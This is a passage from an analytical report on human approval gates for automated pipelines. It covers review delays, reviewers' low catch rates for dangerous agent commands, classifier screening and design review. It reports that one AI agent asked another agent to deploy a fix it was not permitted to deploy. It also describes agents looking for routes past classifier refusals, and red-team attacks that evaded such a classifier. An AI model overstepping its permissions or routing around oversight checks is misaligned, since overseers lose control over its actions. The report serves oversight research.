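Approving limits in advance also reduces the number of stops. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a researcher approved the agent's objective, method, permitted samples and number of measurements all at once, and software checked each request against those limits. The longest period without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples. If each had needed a person's approval, the instrument could have stood idle for most of that time.

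### Two holds on a 480-plate loop

According to the round-by-round count, the GPT-5 loop ran 480 plates in six rounds over six months. A two-day hold before each round would have added 12 days, or about 7%. If the deadline had been fixed at six months, the team would instead have lost those 12 days of work, about 40% of an average round.

The same two-day hold would matter much more in a faster loop. If a round took three days, the team could fit 60 rounds into 180 days without the hold, but only 36 with a hold before each round.

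Now suppose a person instead spends 15 minutes reviewing each plate design. That takes 120 reviewer-hours, or three full working weeks. Spread evenly over six months, the work would fill only about 12% of one person's time, and the queue formula would predict almost no waiting. But the plates came in rounds of very different sizes. The first round had 146 plates, which would take 36.5 hours to review, and the second had 32, which would take eight.

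If nothing could start until the reviewer had finished the whole round, these reviews would add 15 eight-hour working days in total, more than the two-day holds. If each plate could start as soon as it passed review, the robots could begin after 15 minutes. One reviewer could clear 32 plates in a working day, while the laboratory averaged fewer than three a day over the six months. The reviewer would therefore usually stay ahead of the robots, and the reviews would add very little time to the project.

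### Measured review times

Reviewers at large software companies usually respond within about a day. Google expects feedback within 24 working hours, and developers at Meta start to find a review slow after about 24 hours, according to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023).

More recent figures for AI-written code conflict. LinearB's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* studied proposed changes from 4,800 teams. According to Larridin's summary, changes by AI agents waited 1,055 minutes for a reviewer to pick them up, compared with 201 minutes for the comparison group. However, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that developers merged agents' performance improvements into the main code after a median of 0.03 hours, compared with 2.65 hours for human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*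 (2026) also found faster merges for agents, but the difference was negligible.

A median of 0.03 hours is less than two minutes, hardly enough for a careful review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most changes that people made together with AI closed without any explicit review. Merge times also leave out rejected changes, and the performance study found that agents' changes were less likely to be accepted. Fast merges and slow reviews can therefore both occur. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As their teams adopted AI, the median review came to take more than five times as long, and more changes were merged without review.

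An automated reviewer can be much quicker. The one described in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* takes about 20 minutes on average.

Much of the work in reviewing a DNA order is checking the customer. Acelas writes in *AI to screen DNA orders* that companies report a flagged order can take trained staff several hours. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), a later test by Acelas and colleagues, found that a manual customer check cost $14.04 at $54 an hour, which works out to about 16 minutes. AI assistance cut the cost to $1.18, including a person's review of the AI's report. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), short pieces of DNA can arrive within 24 hours of an order and gene-length fragments in about a week. A hold of several hours is therefore much more noticeable for the short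 pieces.

University committees usually take weeks. The biosafety figures below come from Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* for fiscal 2024. The other two rows come from the university's fiscal 2025 reports on research with human subjects and research with animals.

| Type of review | Median days from submission to approval |
|---|---|
| Biosafety, new protocol, full committee | 57 |
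| Biosafety, new protocol, biosafety officer | 26 |
| Biosafety, amendment, full committee | 39 |
| Biosafety, amendment, biosafety officer | 4 |
| Human subjects, new study, full board | 14, 39 and 23 in successive quarters |
| Animals, new study, designated reviewer | 28, 55 and 34 in successive quarters |

A new biosafety protocol took 57 days, with a median of 32 days in review. Applicants probably spent much of the rest answering questions and revising their forms, so hiring more reviewers would shorten only part of the wait.

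The University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS) publishes similar figures for its human-subjects board. *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) gives an average of 12 business days for the lighter forms of review, and *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives 12.5. Between the two years, applications rose 9% and reviewers' average response time rose from 7 days to 9.6 business days. Busy reviewers could explain this pattern, but so could a change in staff or harder applications.

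### When the delay itself does harm

While a security patch waits for review, attackers can exploit the vulnerability it fixes. Suppose each day of exposure costs $50,000 on average, 1 patch in 100 would cause a $1 million outage, and review catches half of those bad patches. Review then prevents an average of $5,000 of damage per patch, a tenth of what a one-day wait costs. Even ignoring the reviewer's pay, review is worth doing only if it delays the patch by less than 2.4 hours.

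Reviewing medicines raises the same problem. Patients may die waiting for a treatment to be reviewed, or from a faulty batch that skipped review. A planner who counts only the deaths from faulty batches will make the review too slow.

These cases are a good argument against a slow gate, but the operator can often add an expedited path instead of removing the gate. In the simplest version, urgent items move to the front of the queue and get an equally thorough review. If one reviewer is busy 90% of the time and review lengths are exponentially distributed, giving priority to a random tenth of items cuts their average wait from nine review-times to about one and raises the average wait for the rest to 9.9. If half the items have priority, though, the rest wait more than 16 review-times on average, so someone other than the submitter should decide which items are urgent.

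An expedited path can also use a different reviewer or move the review to after the action. At Indiana University, the biosafety officer completed 189 amendments in fiscal 2024 and the full committee completed only seven. At Meta, an engineer can release a change immediately and have a person review it afterwards if its risk score is among the lowest 5% and it passes the automated checks. The company must still be able to undo the change when the review happens. *SARC* gives the general rule that human oversight is too slow for an action if the average wait for an answer is longer than the time in which the action can be undone.

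Urgent work still needs a review gate. Anthropic has an agent that investigates alerts and can write a fix but not deploy it. Clinton reports that after a model upgrade, the agent contacted another AI agent on its own initiative and asked it to push a fix into production. A human review gate caught the attempt.

Operators should build the expedited approval path before they need it, because people under time pressure may otherwise bypass approval. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the researcher approved the campaign's limits and about 20 minutes later wanted to raise the maximum number of measurements from 20 to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the team wrote the new limit directly into the campaign's record, bypassing the approval process.

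## How often human reviewers catch the fault

A pause delays work whether or not the reviewer notices anything wrong, so a gate's value depends heavily on how often the reviewer catches faults. Much of the recent evidence on this comes from AI coding agents, programs that write code and run commands on a developer's computer. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that in April 2026, 15 of 21 agent products stopped before a risky command, showed it to the developer and waited for approval. Each request is a small gate, and a developer may face dozens or hundreds a day.

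### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of such gates with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor hired them for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text was different.

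The testers blocked the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in auto mode, a language model that judges an agent's actions before they run. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company's head-to-head counts give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

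Using both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, even lower than their overall rate, so they were a poor backup for it.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of the drop may come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

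The study has several weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

The comparison also leaves out false stops, since Anthropic does not report how many routine commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. This classifier probably did not get its score by blocking nearly everything, because Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false-stop rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents.

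The 13.6% comes from testers answering a stream of quick requests. A biosafety officer who spends a morning on one application has more time and information, and may catch much more. But a laboratory that asks a technician to approve every robot command should expect a result closer to the testers' until it has measured its own.

### Approvals in real use

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action. This approval rate doesn't prove that they are careless, because most actions are safe. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

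The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. People are evidently willing to say no when they see a whole plan, but they may just want a different approach, so the 39% is not a detection rate. Nobody has shown that plan reviewers catch more dangers.

At some point, 62% of users have either switched off the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off, and the detection rate is zero while they are off. This avoidance is part of approval fatigue, in which people face so many prompts that they approve them without reading or find a way to avoid them.

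Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

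This supports the experiment's result, but less strongly than it appears to. Users chose whether to use auto mode, and those who did may have had safer projects. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. If those systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage will fall even if auto mode prevents nothing.

The independent study *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Harm was confirmed in 158, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information for a sensible decision, with some overlap. Public reports can't give a detection rate because few people report an approval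 prompt that worked.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that careful code review did not carry over to approving actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Code review can't make up for poorly reviewed actions, because an agent may delete a file or read a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

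### Why people approve without looking

Habit is the simplest explanation. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. A third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something," which defeated the purpose of a time-saving tool. Almost half said they read requests carefully. Some of them may be right, but the low detection rate in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to measure how carefully people review requests instead of asking them.

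Anthropic's testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so habit that builds up during the session can't explain all the misses. The testers may have arrived with the habit or had other reasons to approve.

A request can also give the reviewer too little information. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, so an attentive reviewer could read the whole request and still miss the danger. This probably matters less for Anthropic's result, because the company describes its test commands as clearly dangerous.

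Another cause is trust in automation. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. This is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm, but a gate is meant to catch the occasional mistakes of a normally reliable tool. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to check requests less closely, so the agents with the most freedom may get the least scrutiny.

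Finally, people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1 in 100 did. In some later experiments, volunteers corrected many of these mistakes when they could take back an answer, which suggests that they had been answering "no" automatically.

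The same thing could happen with "approve". Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, so rarity may have contributed to the result. Anthropic did not test sessions where dangerous commands were more common, so its study can't separate the effect of rarity from that of habit. In a pipeline, improving the designs may make reviewers worse at catching faults, because they will see fewer of them.

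### Asking less often

Sending reviewers fewer requests, for example by having them approve a whole campaign at once, could help. If the drop from 17% to 5% is mostly due to fatigue, shorter sessions could more than triple the detection rate late in the day. But 17% is still poor, so fewer requests can't be the whole solution.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested two ways of asking for approval less often. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

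One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred ten to the group, including all seven that went too far. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Rules set by the user |
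|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model cut the number of requests by almost half, but the people who received fewer requests were no stricter. Seven of the ten requests they saw were for excessive actions, so the rarity of such requests can't explain why they approved almost half of them. Some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. The session was also too short for much fatigue to build up, so a longer trial might have favoured the group with fewer requests.

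The participants who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, but Yan did not test this. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after the random assignment, so the comparison is not perfectly fair.

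The "never" rules stopped all 31 excessive actions they covered. In a pipeline, a rule that forbids a reagent can help in the same way, but sending each use to a tired reviewer may not help much.

### Showing effects instead of commands

Reviewers could also do better if they saw what a command would change. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent run a command but keeps the changes separate from the user's real files. It then lists every file the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can undo the changes, and nothing becomes permanent until the user accepts it.

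A test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly destroyed or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code ran into trouble on ten and stopped to ask the user on the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the remaining three, but they were still on hold, so a user could have rejected them.

These results are for an AI agent reading the list of changes, and no human reviewers took part. In one of the three failures, the agent saw that a script had deleted the source code and decided that this was normal. A person in a hurry might do the same. Wu and colleagues' survey provides some evidence on people. Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of code changes were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands, without checking them. This is only a correlation, and careful developers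 may be more likely both to inspect code changes and to check risky actions.

YoloFS also interrupted users less often. On 112 routine tasks, it needed 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and its success rate was about the same.

The approach works only if the action can be undone. A leaked password can't be made secret again, so YoloFS prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files. A laboratory can't run a chemical reaction provisionally either. The nearest equivalent is to simulate the run and show the reviewer the predicted volumes, temperatures and products, which helps only as far as the simulation is accurate.

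### Planted faults

A team can measure its reviewers' detection rate by slipping known bad items into the queue and counting how many they stop. Anthropic's experiment worked this way. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

The planted item must be harmless even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic did this by changing only the displayed text. A laboratory could plant a design file with a known error and have its software block that file from reaching the robots, whatever the reviewer decides.

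Small tests give only rough estimates. Anthropic's 13.6% comes from 1,053 planted commands, so it is accurate to about two percentage points for testers like these. If a laboratory plants 20 faults and its reviewers catch ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The laboratory could narrow that range by pooling results over several months, provided that the reviewers and the type of work stay similar.

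Planting faults to measure how often reviewers catch them may also improve detection, because reviewers see faults more often and have a reason to keep looking. The measured detection rate can therefore be too high. If 1 item in 20 is a planted fault and only 1 in 1,000 is a real one, reviewers will be more alert than they would be without the test. The team should keep planting faults after measuring the rate, or expect the rate to fall when it stops. The planted faults also need to resemble real ones, because reviewers who learn to spot an obviously wrong volume of water may still miss a plausible mistake in a reagent.

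### A second reviewer

If one person catches 13.6% of faults, two people working independently would catch about 25%, and it would take five to catch just over half. Adding people is an inefficient way to fix a gate where nobody is paying attention. It works much better when each reviewer is good, since two who each catch 70% would together catch 91%.

These figures assume that the reviewers miss different faults. This is more likely if the second reviewer decides without knowing the first reviewer's answer and looks at different evidence. For example, one could check the design file while the other checks a simulation of the design.

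### Software first, people for the hard cases

Wang and colleagues recommend having an automated screen examine every item and pass only the suspicious ones to people. They argue that people remain necessary because a request such as "fix this bug" doesn't contain everything the user wants, and even a perfect model can't recover the missing information. An attacker may also be able to fool the checking model.

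Auto mode's own errors support the first part of this argument. In an early test by Anthropic, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change does not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

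A screening classifier can greatly increase the share of faults among the items people see. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier misses 17% of those and wrongly stops 0.4% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would stop 83 dangerous ones and about 400 safe ones. A reviewer would then examine fewer than 500 cases, about one in six of them dangerous. This should reduce both fatigue and the rare-target effect.

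A more cautious screen would miss fewer dangerous actions but give people more to review. Auto mode first applies a quick filter, which missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions but wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower check then re-examines whatever the filter stopped, which cuts false stops to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. If people did the second check instead, they would have to review about 8,600 cases in the same example, only about 1 in 90 of them dangerous.

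Reviewers can also approve dangerous actions that the classifier stopped. If the classifier stops 83% of dangerous actions and reviewers then approve 46% of those, as Yan's participants did with the excessive actions, the two together stop only 45%. For the most dangerous actions, the classifier's refusal should probably be final unless someone with more authority overrules it. Similarly, auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

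For other actions, auto mode lets the agent look for a safer route after a refusal and asks a person to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This reduces interruptions but gives the agent several chances to find an action the classifier will allow. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples and found ways past it. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after it made improvements. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

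### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

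Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum detection rate and, with one exception, does not require work to wait for approval. A stop button does not create a mandatory pause, because the system keeps running until somebody presses it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

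Awareness may not help much by itself. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents differs from knowing about one's own bias, but the result gives little support for relying on warnings as a safeguard.

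Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. One reason was a shortage of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

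Many automated pipelines will probably fall outside Article 14. Under the 2026 regulation, software used only to improve performance, automate work or check non-safety aspects of quality does not count as a safety component. Factory machinery will come under separate rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must write these rules to reflect the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight.

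## Pausing after design, before anything is made

A reviewer who steps in right after design has to predict from a file how the finished thing will behave.

Rule checks compare the file with fixed limits, as the Ginkgo schema did with volumes and stock. A simulation predicts how the design will behave, such as where a bracket will bend under a load. Hazard analysis identifies what could go wrong. In one common form, failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list every part, each way it could fail and what that failure would do to the rest of the system. Experts read the design to judge what the rules don't cover, such as whether it solves the right problem.

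These methods can find many defects. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, studied 171 software projects whose teams removed 44% of all recorded defects before they began coding.

Other faults appear only when someone builds the design. Nobody could have learned from GPT-5's plate files that the dispensers would have trouble with some stock solutions, or that the best recipe would make far less protein in small wells than in tubes.

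### A critical design review

Spacecraft engineers have one of the most formal versions of this gate. A NASA project holds its critical design review after the agency has set the project's budget and schedule, according to *NASA* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The review determines whether the design is stable enough to proceed with final design and fabrication.

NASA's systems engineering rulebook, *NPR 7123.1D*, requires a project to have dealt with the issues from earlier reviews and completed its subsystem reviews before the design review. The technical team, the project manager and the review's chair also agree on the success criteria in advance, which makes it harder to relax them later to suit the design.

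The team then submits a detailed design and shows that it meets every requirement or has a waiver. The team also supplies build specifications, safety analyses and a list of single point failures, which are parts that could each bring down the whole system if they failed. It must explain why the risk from each one is acceptable.

Reviewers judge all this against 20 criteria. They check, for example, that the design has spare mass, power and memory, that the connections between subsystems are settled, and that a factory could make it.

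Reviewers record problems in writing. European space projects call this record a review item discrepancy. ECSS (2008), the European space standards body, defines it as an issue that conflicts with a requirement, a review objective or a design goal. At PPPL, a fusion laboratory in Princeton, the review board makes a recommendation on each written comment, and an administrator logs the comments. The responsible engineer drafts a response, gets it approved and carries it out before the comment is closed.

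NASA can let a project proceed with some items unresolved if there is an acceptable plan and schedule for resolving them. Engineers can track those items over months of fabrication, but an automated pipeline may start building within seconds of its release, so it should stay paused until every serious item is resolved.

Even this review does not rely on the design alone. NASA also expects completed tests of the materials, along with test units or simulations. Evidence from weapons programmes suggests that such preparation helps. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) compared 21 of them:

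| By the critical design review, the programme had | Unit cost growth | Schedule growth |
|---|---|---|
| Released at least 90% of its drawings | −5.5% | 10.3% |
| Released fewer | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| Tested an integrated prototype | Not given | 13.3% |
| Not tested one | Not given | 43.2% |

This is only a correlation across a small group, and a programme that uses familiar technology will find it easier both to finish its drawings and to stay within budget. Still, the programmes with unfinished drawings also went through the review, so a review does not guarantee that the design is ready.

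GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) found that weapons programmes have historically reported most of their cost growth after the critical design review. Some of that growth probably came from problems that only building could reveal, although managers may also have been slow to report problems they knew about. A demanding early gate has a drawback if it makes an approved design hard to change. GAO warned in 2025 that weapons programmes can get locked into rigid requirements, which then cause delays.

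### Whether late fixes cost more

The main argument for early gates is that a fault costs far more to fix the longer it survives. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimated this increase at NASA for requirements errors, which are mistakes in describing what a system must do. Menzies and colleagues looked for the same increase in a set of software projects and did not find it.

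| Stage at which the team fixes a requirements error | NASA estimate, relative cost | Software projects, median minutes per error |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 12–13 |
| Design | 3–8 | 9–10 |
| Manufacturing or coding | 7–16 | 10–13 |
| Integration and test | 21–78 | 24–33 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 | No data |

The NASA figures are for a system with both hardware and software, such as a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. One of the three methods behind them used a hypothetical project, so they are partly modelled. Menzies and colleagues also checked nine sources that the NASA paper cited as evidence that costs rise. Only one contained real data from multiple projects, and four were fictitious examples. This weakens the supporting literature more than NASA's own estimates, which drew on five of the agency's projects.

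The software figures come from detailed time logs. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of errors it found, so the figures include time spent looking for errors as well as fixing them. Of all the error types they studied, only planning errors showed a statistically significant increase, from a median of 8 minutes each in requirements review to 24 in unit testing, when developers test small pieces of code.

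The data rule out a typical increase in fix time of tenfold or more before delivery, but not a smaller one. Fix times varied so much that the statistical test could have missed a doubling or tripling. The slowest tenth of requirements errors took at least 42 minutes each to fix in requirements review and at least 126 in system testing.

The software study also has no data from after delivery, when faults can do the most damage. All 171 teams used the Team Software Process, a method with careful planning and early inspections, which may have kept late fixes easy. Two of the study's four authors worked for the institute that developed the method.

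Each result fits a different kind of product. The median software project lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code, and many were web portals or banking systems. A late change to one of these may mean editing a few files and rerunning the tests. On a spacecraft, it can mean new drawings, new parts and repeated tests, and after launch a repair may be impossible. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), the software researchers Barry Boehm and Victor Basili said that fixing a problem after delivery often costs about 100 times as much as fixing it early, but closer to 5 times as much for small, non-critical systems.

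One product can contain both kinds of work. Menzies and colleagues give the example of an aircraft carrier, where a bad decision about the overall structure may be too expensive to reverse, while developers can keep revising the software for a radar display.

Automation makes it more important to separate rework from damage. If software can redesign a part overnight and a machine can remake it in the morning, a late fix may be cheap even for hardware. But automation does not make it cheaper to treat an injured worker or replace a rare sample, so a planner should estimate these losses directly instead of multiplying the cost of an early fix by 100.

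### Thousands of designs, few of them built

A critical design review examines one design that a team has spent years on, whereas an AI system can produce thousands of designs in a day, most of which nobody will build.

In the worked example, the pipeline builds an average of one faulty design per run. Reading all 10,000 designs costs $500,000 and, at a 20% detection rate, prevents an average of 0.2 faulty builds, or $2.5 million per faulty build prevented. Reading only the 1,000 designs chosen for building prevents the same number for $50,000, or $250,000 each. At 15 minutes per design, reading all 10,000 would take 2,500 hours, more than one person works in a year.

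Reviewing only the shortlist is ten times as efficient as reviewing every design, if unbuilt designs are harmless. Reviewers with fewer designs to read may also be more willing to reject one. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, for example, reject 39% of its plans.

The shortlist can, however, contain a higher proportion of faulty designs than the full set. If an error in a simulator's model makes it overrate certain designs, those designs will tend to be chosen. Reviewers who rely on the same simulator will miss the fault, so they need other evidence, such as a second model or measurements from similar designs.

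Another option is to review the design tool once and then let people use it freely. If an evaluation costs $200,000 and covers 20 runs, it costs $10,000 per run, a fifth as much as reading the shortlist. The evaluation could reveal a systematic fault, such as a tool that ignores toxicity, but would miss an occasional error like GPT-5's mistake in converting nanolitres.

The evaluation also goes out of date when the tool changes. An evaluation of GPT-5 from the first round of the Ginkgo loop would have been a poor guide to what the model could do once it had a computer and internet access.

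For accidental faults, the best combination is probably to evaluate the tool, run quick software checks on every design and have people review the shortlist. Deliberate misuse is a different problem, because the user may be trying to get a harmful design out of a tool that works correctly.

### Limiting who can use a design tool

Biosecurity experts have proposed limits on biological design tools, which are AI programs that design proteins and other biological molecules or predict their structure. The most common proposal is managed access, in which people send requests to a server the developer controls and never receive the model. The developer can then monitor requests and results, restrict use and stop users from retraining the model. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it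 in private.

Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, concludes that managed access is probably not the right approach for current tools, although more capable ones may soon need it. Academic groups build many of these tools and could not afford to run a controlled service. Managed access would also make it harder for other scientists to improve a model or build on it. Security experts have not defined the threats clearly enough for developers to know which tools to restrict or who should have access.

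The burden on honest researchers can be large even if each application is short. Suppose 10,000 people want to use a tool, one of them intends harm, and each spends a day applying. Together they spend about 40 working years. That could still be worthwhile if it prevents an epidemic, but not if the dangerous applicant can download a similar tool elsewhere.

Rivera proposes that the US government work with outside experts to define which capabilities are dangerous, and apply extra review only to tools that have them. Training compute is a poor guide to which tools need review, because a specialised model can be very capable without much of it. National laboratories could host the riskiest models, which would spare university groups the expense.

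AI agents may make such limits easier to evade. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents may be able to imitate a restricted tool using published papers and open-source software, or restore abilities that a developer removed by filtering the training data. It also cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into individual tools.

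For higher-risk work, the Forum suggests access restrictions, additional authorisation, logging, human review and monitoring of an agent across all the tools it uses. Developers could also give trusted users working on defences access to a tool before opening it more widely. The Forum represents companies that build these agents and calls its analysis preliminary. It does not estimate how much its proposals would reduce misuse or burden researchers.

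Access limits are most useful for a capability that is not yet available elsewhere. A developer has to decide on them before release, because it cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

### When the design itself is dangerous

Reviewing only the shortlist works for brackets because a bad design does no harm until someone makes it. Some designs, however, are dangerous as information. A program that breaks into hospital computers can be used as soon as someone has the file, and the genetic sequence of a more contagious virus could help anyone with the means to make the virus.

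In these cases, the next gate comes too late. A gate before synthesis controls only the pipeline's own machines, and a copied file can go to a different laboratory. Screening DNA orders may stop some of those copies, but only at suppliers that do it.

Rivera reports that several protein designers at a January 2025 workshop argued that the hazard arises only when someone makes a designed molecule, and that finding a design that works takes extensive physical testing. Rivera accepts this for current tools but expects it to become less true as they improve, and argues that catching threats at the design stage would be better.

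The danger of stolen design files depends largely on how often the designs work. If 1 in 1,000 works, the thief still needs a laboratory that can make and test hundreds of candidates. If half of them work, making two or three will probably be enough. Stolen files therefore become more dangerous as design tools become more accurate, even if the gate before synthesis stays just as strict.

Review of computer-based pathogen research has to start before the tool produces anything. Rivera recommends narrowly defining which of this research needs additional review, before funding and again before deployment. A broad definition would also delay work on vaccines.

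The pipeline also needs a check between the tool and its user. Software can screen each request before the tool runs and hold back a suspicious result before anyone receives it. If a person has to examine the result, the operator should limit who can open the file and prevent copying. The operator also has to protect or delete the refused designs, because anyone who stole them would have the most dangerous files already sorted from the rest.

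## Pausing before synthesis

The value of a gate before synthesis depends on what happens if the reviewer is wrong. A faulty set of chip masks is hard to correct, while a developer can throw away a bad software build. A piece of DNA may be cheap to make but dangerous as soon as it exists.

### Chip masks

A chip factory prints circuits by shining light through masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. Before ordering the masks, the design team goes through sign-off, a final set of checks on the layout file. Software compares the layout with the intended circuit, looks for lines and gaps that break the factory's rules, and calculates whether signals will still arrive on time when the chip is hot or its supply voltage is low. Engineers must fix or formally accept each violation before they send the file to the factory, a step called tape-out.

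Factories rarely publish mask prices, but industry estimates run from about $2 million for a full set at the 28-nanometre generation, which dates from 2011, to $30 million or more at 3 nanometres. The first chips arrive several months after tape-out. If the chips have a fault, engineers can sometimes work around it in the chip's own software or replace only the masks for the upper wiring layers. Otherwise the company has to buy a new set and wait again.

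Chip designs often pass sign-off with faults. Wilson Research Group regularly surveys chip projects for Siemens, which sells software for checking designs and so benefits if checking looks difficult. In 2024, only 14% of projects reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first chips needed no second attempt, down from 24% in 2022. Even a very good gate could produce a figure this low. If a design has 200 serious faults and the checks catch each one with a probability of 99%, the chance of catching them all is only 13%.

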